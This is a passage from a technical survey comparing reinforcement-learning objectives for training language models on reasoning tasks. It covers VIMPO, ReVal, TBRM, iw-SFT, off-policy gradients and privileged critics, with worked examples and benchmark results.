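Averaging both sides over the tokens that π would choose turns ρ into K and Q into V:

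βK(sₜ) = V(sₜ) − β log Z(sₜ).

Subtract the second equation from the first, and Z disappears:

β( ρₜ − K(sₜ) ) = Q(sₜ,aₜ) − V(sₜ) = r(sₜ,aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

This gives a recurrence for the values,

V(sₜ₊₁) = V(sₜ) + β( ρₜ − K(sₜ) ) − r(sₜ,aₜ).

Starting from V(prompt), one can calculate the value after every token without a critic. A finished response must have a value of zero. For most policies the calculated value is something else, and VIMPO trains on the square of that error. With one reward R at the end, and the mean reward R̄ of the responses to the same prompt as the estimate of V(prompt), the loss is

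L_V = ½ ( Σₜ β( ρₜ − sg[K(sₜ)] ) − (R − R̄) )².

SPO squares almost the same sum as VIMPO, but it omits the K terms and uses a separately sampled soft value instead of R̄. VIMPO computes R̄ from the eight responses it already samples.

With the stop-gradient on K(s), training can reduce the error only by changing the probabilities of the tokens in the response. Suppose a wrong response contains "b" in a state where the model could also have chosen "a" or "c", and the sum must fall to reduce the loss. Without the stop-gradient, training could lower the sum by shifting probability between "a" and "c", away from the reference policy, which raises K(s) and leaves "b" as likely as before.

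### The cost that VIMPO's values omit

If L_V is zero for every response, the policy satisfies Kang and colleagues' starting condition. The terms β(ρₜ − K(sₜ)) average to zero under π, so if they add up to R − R̄ for every response, each must equal the change in expected reward at its token. But this policy isn't the optimum of the usual KL-penalised objective.

In the two-token example with β = 1, both policies choose "b" after "a" with probability 0.731. VIMPO assigns the state after "a" its expected reward, 0.731. The soft value is 0.620, because it also subtracts the KL cost of the second token. VIMPO therefore opens with "a" with probability

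exp(0.731) / ( exp(0.731) + 1 ) = 0.675,

while the optimum is 0.650. Each token pays for its own departure from the reference policy but ignores the departures it makes necessary later.

Here the loss is negligible, since the expected reward minus all KL penalties is 0.356, compared with 0.357 at the optimum. The difference in behaviour can be much larger at a small β. Suppose a reference policy picks between two openings with equal probability, then succeeds 90% of the time after the first and 1% of the time after the second, with the next token deciding the outcome. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum chooses the first opening 98.9% of the time, while VIMPO's solution chooses it 51.1% of the time. VIMPO's policy succeeds more than 99% of the time after either opening, so the expected rewards are nearly equal, and its choice of opening doesn't account for the much larger change from the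 reference policy that the second opening requires.

Kang and colleagues made this choice deliberately. It lets them control where the KL penalty enters, and they don't have to estimate future penalties. A developer who cares only about correct answers would lose little in this example. But the choice means that VIMPO solves a different problem from KLQ, OREO or ReVal, even with perfect training.

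In practice, training also stops far from either solution. Kang and colleagues use β = 0.0005. If half the responses to a prompt are correct, a correct one has R − R̄ = 0.5, and the sum of ρₜ − K(sₜ) would have to reach 1,000 to match that after multiplication by β. Responses have at most 4,096 tokens, and an average of 0.01 over a thousand tokens would contribute only 0.005 to the error. L_V therefore behaves almost like a policy gradient with weight R − R̄ on every token, which is GRPO without clipping or division by the standard deviation. By itself, L_V doesn't distinguish a decisive token from a routine one in the same response.

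### What the token advantage measures

The distinction has to come from VIMPO's second loss. The left side of the recurrence supplies an advantage for each token,

Âₜ = β( ρₜ − K(sₜ) ),

which can also be accumulated over later tokens with PPO's λ. VIMPO normalises these numbers over the batch, treats them as constants and passes them to PPO's clipped loss. The complete loss is L_V plus c_A times this actor loss, with c_A = 0.005.

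Âₜ does not include the reward, so a token chosen in the same state gets the same one-step advantage whether the response is correct or wrong. The advantage measures whether training has raised the token's probability by more than the average for that state. It reflects correctness only to the extent that earlier updates through L_V have already trained the policy toward correct responses. At the first update the policy equals the reference, so every advantage is zero.

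Errors can reinforce themselves for the same reason. Suppose noise has raised the probability of the wrong token "a" from 0.5 to 0.6 after an opening "a". With β = 1, the advantage is +0.162 for "a" and −0.243 for the correct token "b". The actor loss then makes "a" even more likely, and only L_V counteracts this.

More generally, the average of ρ times the gradient of log π, over tokens sampled from π, is the gradient of K(s). Before clipping and normalisation, the expected one-step actor update therefore raises the KL divergence from the reference policy in every state the model visits, amplifying changes that the policy has already begun to make. The update doesn't settle at 0.675 in the two-token example either, because K(s) still has a gradient there.

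This is consistent with the ablation, in which training with L_V alone improved accuracy slowly. Adding the actor loss made learning much faster and moved the policy much further from the reference. A run with larger β and c_A learned quickly for 50 steps, then levelled off near the accuracy reached with L_V alone.

Kang and colleagues test credit assignment directly by comparing one correct and one wrong solution to a counting problem. They sampled 32 continuations at each of ten points and found that the chance of success fell after the wrong solution began to overcount. VIMPO's accumulated advantages followed a broadly similar pattern. However, they rescaled both curves to run from their minimum to their maximum, which hides whether an advantage was positive or negative. One problem also can't establish a general pattern. Singh and colleagues found in gradient tests that log-ratios carried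 no useful token-level information, but VIMPO subtracts K(s) and trains differently, so it would need its own test.

### VIMPO against GRPO

Kang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 54,400 mathematics problems, with eight responses per prompt. Their GRPO baseline has no KL penalty and averages its loss over all tokens in the batch. In a second pair of runs, they flipped each reward with 25% probability, so some wrong answers counted as correct and vice versa. The table gives accuracy in percent, measured against the true answers in all runs.

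| Method | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 54.0 | 8.6 | 3.6 | 18.0 | 21.1 |
| GRPO | 79.6 | 19.3 | 17.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| VIMPO | 81.6 | 21.7 | 20.8 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| GRPO, 25% flipped | 75.2 | 13.0 | 11.7 | 28.9 | 32.2 |
| VIMPO, 25% flipped | 78.2 | 18.3 | 14.9 | 32.3 | 35.9 |

VIMPO leads on every benchmark, by an average of 2.1 points with true rewards and 3.7 points with flipped rewards. Each result comes from a single training run, so we don't know how much the lead depends on the random seed. Kang and colleagues tuned β and c_A for VIMPO but did not tune the shared settings separately for either method. The runs with flipped rewards also stopped after 200 steps while the others trained to the end, so the drop between the two halves of the table doesn't show how much the noise hurt performance.

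Kang and colleagues attribute the robustness to the actor loss, whose weights don't depend directly on any single label. That is plausible, since the log-ratios accumulate many updates and individual errors partly average out. A simpler possible explanation is that L_V, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight responses to a prompt are wrong and noise marks one of them correct. GRPO gives that response a weight of 2.65, compared with 1 for a correct response in an evenly split group. The corresponding weights in L_V are 0.875 and 0.5, a ratio of 1.75. A GRPO run without the division would help to separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one.

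VIMPO needs the full next-token distributions of both models to compute K(s) exactly. Kang and colleagues expect this to require a lot of computing resources for larger models or longer responses.

### Bellman Policy Optimization

BPO, the method of Song and colleagues from the previous section, starts from a similar whole-response error but measures log-ratios from the policy that generated the latest batch, so its steps accumulate. In the two-token example with η = 1, exact BPO updates would raise the probability of "ab" from 25% to 45.5% and then to 68.2%, whereas the solution of VIMPO's value loss stays at 49.3%. BPO's practical loss gives every token of a response the same GRPO advantage, so it doesn't assign credit as finely as VIMPO's is designed to. In smaller tests on Qwen3-4B-Base, BPO averaged 24.1% to 25.8% on three years of AIME across all the correction weights tried, while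 GRPO with a looser upper clipping limit reached 20.5%. As in the larger experiment, Song and colleagues picked each run's best checkpoint by its test score.

### ROVER

Learning the values of a fixed policy also avoids the need to track a changing one. *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves that the values of a policy that chooses every token uniformly at random are enough to find a correct answer. If the only reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, a token's value is the probability that choosing the remaining tokens at random would produce a correct response. This probability is above zero exactly when some correct completion exists, so always taking the highest-valued token leads to a correct response if there is one. However, the values are too small to be useful in practice. If only one 100-token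 response is correct and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the right first token has a value of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁵.

Their practical method, ROVER, therefore departs from the theorem. It sets Q to the log-ratio between the current policy and the policy that sampled the batch, and regresses it on the group-centred reward plus the average of the next Q over the whole vocabulary. The samples come from the language model rather than from a policy that picks tokens at random, and every token receives the full reward. On the first update after sampling, all the Q-values are zero and the gradient is that of GRPO without division by the standard deviation. In later updates, the average Q over the vocabulary falls when the next-token distribution sharpens, because most tokens lose probability. This probably discourages the model from becoming too certain, and removing the average made the variety of outputs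 collapse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, ROVER averaged 48.4% on seven benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the best baseline. On three sets of competition problems, its chance of solving a problem within 256 attempts was 16.8 points higher than the best baseline's. With the 4-billion-parameter model, its average lead in single attempts was only 1.2 points. He and colleagues tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, and note that tools or intermediate rewards can break the theorem's assumptions.

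### GN-IVO

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) introduce GN-IVO in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*. The method learns the soft values of unfinished responses by comparing them within a group. For the optimal policy, the consistency equation makes the probability ratio of a prefix, π*(prefix)/π_ref(prefix), proportional to exp(V(s)/β). GN-IVO samples several responses to one prompt, cuts them at the same random position and computes this ratio for each prefix, with the previous iteration's policy as the reference. It then normalizes the ratios across the group and uses a cross-entropy loss to train them to match the normalized values of exp(R/β). V(prompt) cancels in the normalization, so GN-IVO needs no critic. They prove that minimizing the exact loss recovers the soft values up to a constant at each position.

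The loss they actually use normalises the reward weights within each group for stability, which breaks this guarantee for small groups. In the two-token example with β = 1 and groups of two, a model trained with the exact loss starts its response with "a" with the optimal probability of 0.650, but the normalised loss gives 0.616. At β = 0.1, the exact loss gives more than 0.999 and the normalised loss gives 0.75. The token-level signal is also weak immediately after sampling, when all the ratios are 1. Every prefix of a response then gets the same weight, so early tokens get larger updates only because they belong to more prefixes.

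GN-IVO still did well in tests. On a helpful-assistant task with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached a reward of 3.37, compared with 2.56 for a version that treats the whole response as one step and 2.01 for GRPO. The one-step version was slightly better on summaries. In mathematics, where each step of a solution counted as one action, GN-IVO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 30.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.6% for GRPO, a difference of one problem out of 30.

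## Comparison with supervised fine-tuning and policy-gradient training

The published objectives differ mainly in where they store the value and how they tie it to the policy. The model counts in this table include the frozen reference policy but exclude reward models. Counted the same way, SFT needs one model, GRPO needs one, or two if it keeps the KL penalty, and PPO needs three.

| Method | Source of reward | Where the value is stored | What ties value and policy | Training data | Models in memory | Largest model tested |
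|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | Task scores | New heads on a second transformer | Nothing in training; advantages adjust the SFT logits at generation | Fixed, scored | 3 | 1.5B |
| Q-SFT | Task scores, rescaled | Token probabilities | Value is the probability divided by the behaviour policy's | Fixed, scored | 3 | LLaVA-1.6 |
| SFT with a squared reward term | Inferred from demonstrations | Log-sum-exp of the logits | Penalty on implied rewards | Demonstrations | 1 | T5 3B, PaLM 2 Gecko |
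| OREO, DQO | Correct final answer or completed task | Separate network | Squared consistency errors | Fixed, graded | 3 | 7B |
| ShiQ | Score per response or turn | Change in the log-sum-exp | Squared consistency errors | Fixed, scored | 2 | 7B |
| SPO | Correct program | Sampled prompt value plus log-ratios | Definition of Q | Fresh, optionally with stored solutions | 2 | 8B |
| TBRM | Correct final answer | Log-sum-exp at the prompt | One squared error per response | Fresh | 2 | 7B |
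| ReVal | Correct final answer | Change in the log-sum-exp at the prompt | One squared error per response | Fresh and recent | 2 | 7B |
| KLQ | Reward model | Value head on the policy | Regression on Q | Fresh, four passes | 2 | 1B |
| VIMPO | Correct final answer | Group's mean reward plus log-ratios | Squared error in the final implied value | Fresh | 2 | 4B |

With a fixed dataset, ShiQ could use only one model during training, because it needs just a few numbers per token from the reference policy and can compute them in advance. VIMPO can't compute its reference values in advance, because its exact KL terms need the reference policy's full distribution at every new state. The table omits BPO's 30-billion-parameter experiments because they didn't use BPO's squared error.

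Several of these losses differ only in how they handle one term, the value of the prompt. Yuan and colleagues write TBRM and its relatives as the same squared error that combines a response's log-ratio, its reward and this value. The value can come from a separate network, from several sampled responses or from the model's own logits. Pairwise losses cancel it by subtraction.

### Comparing the gradients

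Each method's update multiplies the gradient of a log-probability by a weight. In this table, y is a response with a single final reward R, and R̄ is the mean reward of the group of responses sampled for the same prompt. The table omits constant factors.

| Method | Weight | Weight at the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 1 |
| Filtered SFT | 1 for a good response, 0 otherwise | Unchanged |
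| Policy gradient with group-mean baseline | R − R̄ | R − R̄ |
| ReVal with centred rewards | R − R̄ − β log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) − β( v(s₁) − v_ref(s₁) ) | R − R̄ |
| VIMPO's value loss | R − R̄ − β Σₜ ( ρₜ − K(sₜ) ) | R − R̄ |
| OREO, at token t | R − β Σᵢ≥ₜ ρᵢ − V(sₜ) | R − V(sₜ) |

The ReVal row follows from differentiating its loss. If e is the number inside the square, a gradient step moves the parameters along

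−∇L = −2e ( ∇log π(y) + ∇v(s₁) ).

At the reference policy, the log-ratio and v(s₁) − v_ref(s₁) are both zero, so e = −(R − R̄)/β. The log-probability part of ReVal's step is therefore (2/β)(R − R̄)∇log π(y). In VIMPO's value loss, the log-ratios and KL terms are also zero at the reference policy, leaving β(R − R̄)∇log π(y). Both are the policy gradient with a group-mean baseline, multiplied by a constant. The constant is 100 for ReVal at β = 0.02 and 0.0005 for VIMPO, but Adam-family optimisers rescale gradients by their recent size, so a constant factor matters little unless the loss has other terms.

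Filtered SFT also agrees with them on average at this point, if the starting model wrote the responses. In the two-token example, with each of the four responses included once, filtered SFT uses only the correct response, "ab", and raises the logit of an opening "a" at a rate of 0.125. The centred weights, 0.75 for "ab" and −0.25 for each of the others, give the same rate. When the responses are sampled at random, the baseline makes the gradient less noisy without changing its average direction.

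The second part of ReVal's step comes through v(s₁), and Wang and colleagues omit it from their published gradient. Adding v(s₁) to the first token's log-probability gives that token's logit, so ReVal trains the raw logit of the first token and the normalised log-probabilities of all later ones. Suppose the response starts with "b" 90% of the time and with one other token 10% of the time, and every response earns 1. A policy gradient averages to zero because neither opening is better than the other. ReVal with uncentred rewards raises the logit of whichever token came first, so the gap in favour of "b" widens at an average rate proportional to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, making the first token more predictable without increasing the reward.

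Centring the rewards removes this effect at the first step, because the gradient of v(s₁) is the same for all responses to a prompt and their centred rewards add up to zero. After that, training moves v(s₁) towards the level at which the average error is zero, so v(s₁) acts as a learned baseline.

### When the policy moves

With fresh samples, ReVal's log-probability gradient matches, at every policy, a policy gradient that subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. This match and KLQ's first step on each batch are both cases of an older result. In *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017), Schulman, Chen and Abbeel showed that on samples from the current policy, the gradient of a soft Q-learning loss is a policy gradient plus a term that fits the value function.

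VIMPO's value loss differs from ReVal once the policy has moved away from the reference, even if all the data is fresh, because it omits later tokens' KL terms when updating an early token. A GRPO recipe without a KL penalty also omits the early token's own KL term. With exact training on the two-token example, a policy trained this way would always start with "a".

The methods also differ when training reuses old data. Suppose training keeps reusing the same four stored responses, with weights of 0.75 and −0.25 and no clipping. The upward push on the logit of an opening "a" never shrinks, however likely "a" already is, so the probability of "ab" approaches 1. If the weights include the KL penalty and the group's average is subtracted, the push shrinks as the policy changes and reaches zero when "ab" has a probability of 47.5%, the KL-penalised optimum for β = 1. Storing extra copies of one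 response would not change this point.

### Importance-weighted SFT

SFT can also be modified to behave more like reinforcement learning without learning any values. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, start from the expected reward of the model π, written as an average over responses from the behaviour policy μ:

J(π) = E_μ[ R π(y)/μ(y) ].

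Since x is never smaller than 1 + log x, and rewards are not negative,

J(π) ≥ E_μ[ R log π(y) ] + constant.

If R is 1 for responses that pass a filter and 0 for the rest, the right side is the objective of filtered SFT. Raising this objective raises a lower bound on the expected reward, which helps explain why filtered SFT is a hard baseline to beat. But the bound loosens as the model moves away from μ. In the two-token example, the bound equals the true expected reward, 0.25, at the start. When the model always writes "ab", the expected reward is 1 and the bound is 0.60.

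Applying the same inequality around another policy q gives a different bound:

J(π) ≥ E_μ[ R ( q(y)/μ(y) ) log π(y) ] + constant.

This bound is exact when π equals q. If q is a recent copy of the model, the bound stays tight during training, and its gradient at π = q is the ordinary policy gradient. Each good response has an importance weight of q(y)/μ(y). If the model has become three times as likely as μ to write a correct solution, that solution gets three times the weight. Stored successes then contribute as if the current model had just produced them. Qin and Springenberg call the method iw-SFT. For data with quality scores, they also propose a simpler variant that samples examples in proportion to their scores.

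Qin and Springenberg used iw-SFT to train a model on curated reasoning examples. The model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024 (20 of the 30 problems) and 64.1% on GPQA, both higher than standard SFT achieved on the same data. iw-SFT also outperformed behaviour cloning in simulated robot tasks.

Adding a value function lets training learn from failures. The weights in iw-SFT are never negative, so a wrong response loses probability only when others gain it. A value function predicts how successful a response will be, and a response that is less successful than predicted counts against its tokens. A group mean does this too. A value function can also treat tokens within one response differently, whereas iw-SFT gives the whole response a single weight. If a correct solution contains a mistake and its correction, iw-SFT reinforces both.

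Among value-based methods, OREO and DQO assign credit more finely than iw-SFT because their errors use a value at each token. TBRM, ReVal and SPO apply one error to the whole response, so their credit assignment is no finer than that of iw-SFT, except in how TBRM and ReVal treat the first token. Comparing OREO with iw-SFT on the same stored responses would show how much of OREO's modest lead over filtered SFT on mathematics depends on having values, because iw-SFT, unlike filtered SFT, corrects for changes in the model during training.

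In tasks like the LMRL Gym maze, values can also join parts of different recordings, which a weight on whole responses can't do.

### Two ways to use old responses

A policy gradient is correct for samples from the current policy, but in practice the samples often come from an older one because generation is slow or runs on separate machines. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) ask which updates would still leave the optimal policy unchanged. They allow any weight on a whole response, any baseline that depends only on the prompt, and an optional KL penalty.

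They prove that such an update must have one of two forms at the optimum. The first weights each response by a constant times the ratio of its probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the behaviour policy. The second needs a KL penalty and a baseline equal to the soft value of the prompt. Without the penalty, only the first form is possible, except for responses whose reward equals the baseline.

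The first form uses the same kind of importance weights as iw-SFT. These weights can vary widely between long responses, because a response's ratio is a product over its tokens. If the squared ratio averages 1.01 per token under the behaviour policy, independently at each position, then the squared ratio of a thousand-token response averages about 21,000, and a handful of responses would dominate the training.

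The second form works because of the consistency equation. Under the optimal policy, the reward minus the KL penalty is the same for every response to a prompt (0.357 in the two-token example). Subtracting the group's average penalised reward therefore makes every weight zero, regardless of which policy generated the responses. This is the case in which the updates from the four stored responses shrank to zero.

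Cao and colleagues then show that this update is also a value-based method. It follows the gradient of the variance of the penalised rewards within each prompt, up to a factor of 2β. The same policies minimise this variance and TBRM's loss if the model can shift its first-token logits freely for each prompt. The value of v(s₁) that minimises TBRM's loss is then the average penalised reward, and substituting it turns the squared error into a variance.

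The baseline has to include the penalty as well as the reward. When Wang and colleagues removed v(s₁) from ReVal's loss, they centred only the rewards, so the average log-ratio stayed in the weights. The instability they saw is therefore not evidence against the update that Cao and colleagues analyse. At the optimum of the two-token example, a baseline of 0.25 would still give every stored response a weight of 0.107. A constant weight like this averages out over fresh samples, but with stored responses it keeps pulling the policy towards them.

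A small pull towards the stored responses can be useful. Asymmetric REINFORCE deliberately lowers the baseline by a constant δ. At δ = 0.1, weights of 0.5 and −0.5 become 0.6 and −0.4, which is the same as adding SFT on the stored responses with weight 0.1. Cao and colleagues analyse a KL-penalised form of the method and show that, under certain conditions, lowering the baseline is equivalent to assuming the least favourable rewards that fit the data, so training is less likely to move the policy towards responses the data doesn't contain.

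Without the shift, the guarantee requires the data to cover everything that any policy in the allowed class might generate, whereas with the shift, the trained policy is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. In the second theorem, δ shrinks as the dataset grows, and it would be 0.0044 for 10,000 prompts with eight responses each. Both theorems measure coverage over states, as TBRM's does, so their coverage requirements are just as severe for long responses.

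Unpredictable replies from a user or a tool bias the KL form, just as they do squared consistency errors. Importance weights don't have this problem, because the reply has the same probability under both policies, and that probability cancels in the ratio.

### Is the gain from values or from data reuse?

If a squared whole-response error is equivalent to a KL-penalised policy gradient with a learned baseline, calling the logits Q-values may add little to the training. The main practical gain could come from reusing responses safely. Cao and colleagues don't make this argument and report no experiments supporting it, but their equivalence makes it plausible.

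ReVal's largest gains fit this explanation. They came in the single-problem tests, where ReVal made eight updates per round of generation and GRPO made one. GRPO's importance ratios and clipping also allow several updates per round, so running GRPO with eight would be a fairer comparison.

Methods without token-level values, such as OAPL, also benefit from old data. OAPL needs fewer generated responses without training a value function off-policy, which Ritter and colleagues list as future work. In *Buffer Matters*, Wan (2026) reports that BAPO improves on GRPO by an average of 12.5% on mathematics, planning and visual reasoning. BAPO retests the model on problems that were difficult for it earlier and reuses high-quality responses.

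Reusing responses has limits even with a suitable loss. *BRAT* (2026) warns that updates fitted to a small group also fit chance features of the sampled responses. Repeated passes over the same group then move the policy further from the one that generated it, without a matching gain on other responses. The paper measures this by the cosine between the change in log-probabilities and the centred rewards, adjusted for the KL penalty. ReVal lowers this risk by drawing from a larger store of responses instead of repeating the latest group, but in the single-problem tests, all the stored responses answer one prompt.

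Data reuse can't explain every result. TBRM used each batch once and still slightly outperformed PPO and GRPO in its own paper. VIMPO also beat GRPO, and its mini-batch was as large as its batch, so each response was normally used in one gradient step. These gains are small enough for other details to matter, though. Kang and colleagues also ran GRPO with its original averaging, first within each response and then across responses. This change alone lowered GRPO's average score to 36.6%, and the 0.8-point drop is more than a third of VIMPO's lead.

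A direct test would keep ReVal's stored responses and number of updates but replace its loss with a policy gradient that uses a KL penalty and a penalised group mean as the baseline. If the two methods performed equally well, reading the logits as values would be a matter of interpretation. They could still differ in practice, because ReVal learns its baseline gradually and shares it between similar prompts, while a group mean requires several responses to the same prompt.

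### Better critics for PPO

Another approach keeps PPO's separate critic and makes it more accurate, instead of tying values to the policy. Manvi and colleagues argue that critics have performed poorly on language tasks because they must infer so much from a partial response, including both what a correct answer looks like and what the policy will write next. Almost all of a critic's training signal comes from the final reward, so two states can have the same target even if one is much closer to a solution.

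In-Context Value Learning (ICVL) puts other responses to the same prompt, with their rewards, into the critic's prompt. The average of those rewards roughly estimates the value at the start of the response. For later tokens, the critic can compare the partial solution with attempts that succeeded or failed. The policy never receives this information, so it isn't needed after training.

If the critic's prompt contained the rest of the response and its reward, the critic could predict the reward perfectly, so every advantage would be zero and the policy would learn nothing. Any extra information given to the critic therefore has to be statistically independent of the next token, given the text so far. Other responses to the prompt satisfy this condition, as does a reference answer. Manvi and colleagues tested a critic that was given the response's own outcome. Its training loss was zero, but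 its token values had zero correlation with the true values on new data.

ICVL also avoids the new value head that ILQL adds. It divides the range of rewards into bins, assigns a few of the model's existing output tokens to those bins, and trains their probabilities with cross-entropy. The value is the average of the bin midpoints, weighted by these probabilities. If rewards are only 0 or 1, a single probability of success is enough. Q-SFT also keeps the pretrained output layer and uses cross-entropy, but ICVL's targets are recorded rewards, which stay fixed during training.

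Manvi and colleagues trained the critic entirely on stored responses, then used it to improve a policy with a small amount of fresh data. The critic became more accurate as its prompt included more responses, and policies trained with it improved faster than those trained without it by filtered SFT, DPO or GRPO. They also prove that extra responses can't increase the average prediction error if values are a linear function of fixed features with Gaussian noise, but they offer this result only as intuition.

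In *LE CRITIQUE*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) tested the same idea with several kinds of privileged information. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with three baselines: the group's mean reward, an ordinary critic and a privileged critic.

| Task | Responses per prompt | What the privileged critic saw | Result in training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym, a mixture of puzzles | 1 | The correct answer | Privileged critic best; the ordinary one levelled off earlier |
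| Reasoning Gym | 8 | The correct answer | Privileged critic best, then the ordinary critic, then the group mean |
| CodeIO, predicting a program's input or output | 4 | The three other responses and their rewards | Privileged critic best; the ordinary one slightly below the group mean |
| Sudoku, one cell per turn | 4 | The solved grid | Privileged critic best, with the largest gain over the ordinary one |

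The CodeIO result is informative because the critic received only information already available from GRPO's group of sampled responses. In Sudoku, a critic without the solution has to solve much of the puzzle to judge a move. The evidence covers only training rewards for one model size, averaged over two runs per method on Reasoning Gym and three on the other tasks.

Venkatraman and colleagues used λ = 1, so the critic could only reduce noise. Suppose half of all responses succeed, and the fifth token of a ten-token response decides its success. For a successful response, a perfect critic outputs 0.5 before that token and 1 after it. At λ = 1, the first five tokens get an advantage of 0.5 and the last five get zero. At λ = 0, the fifth token gets 0.5 and the others get zero. GRPO, before dividing by the standard deviation, gives all ten tokens 0.5. A lower λ assigns credit more precisely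 but passes the critic's errors on to the policy. ICVL is meant to make critics accurate enough to use a lower λ, and Manvi and colleagues report that it relies much less on final rewards.

Venkatraman and colleagues point out that the group mean is a simple privileged critic, because it predicts a response's reward from the rewards of the other responses. Their second method, TETHER, uses a weighted average of that mean and the critic's value, with the weight set to best predict the returns, so a poor critic has little influence. In their tests, TETHER improved on the ordinary critic and matched or beat GRPO.

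These critics therefore serve the same purpose as token-level consistency losses, which is to assign credit more finely within a response, and they don't require the policy to reach any optimum first. However, they take more compute to run. A CodeIO response can have 8,192 tokens, so including three other responses can add about 24,600 tokens to the critic's prompt. GRPO, TBRM, ReVal and VIMPO don't have this overhead.

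The published comparisons don't settle which approach is better. TBRM outperformed a version of PPO that used an ordinary critic, and Kang and colleagues didn't compare VIMPO with PPO. Methods that read the value from the policy's own logits can't give the value privileged information without also giving it to the policy, because the two share an input. OREO's separate value network could take a reference answer or other responses as input.
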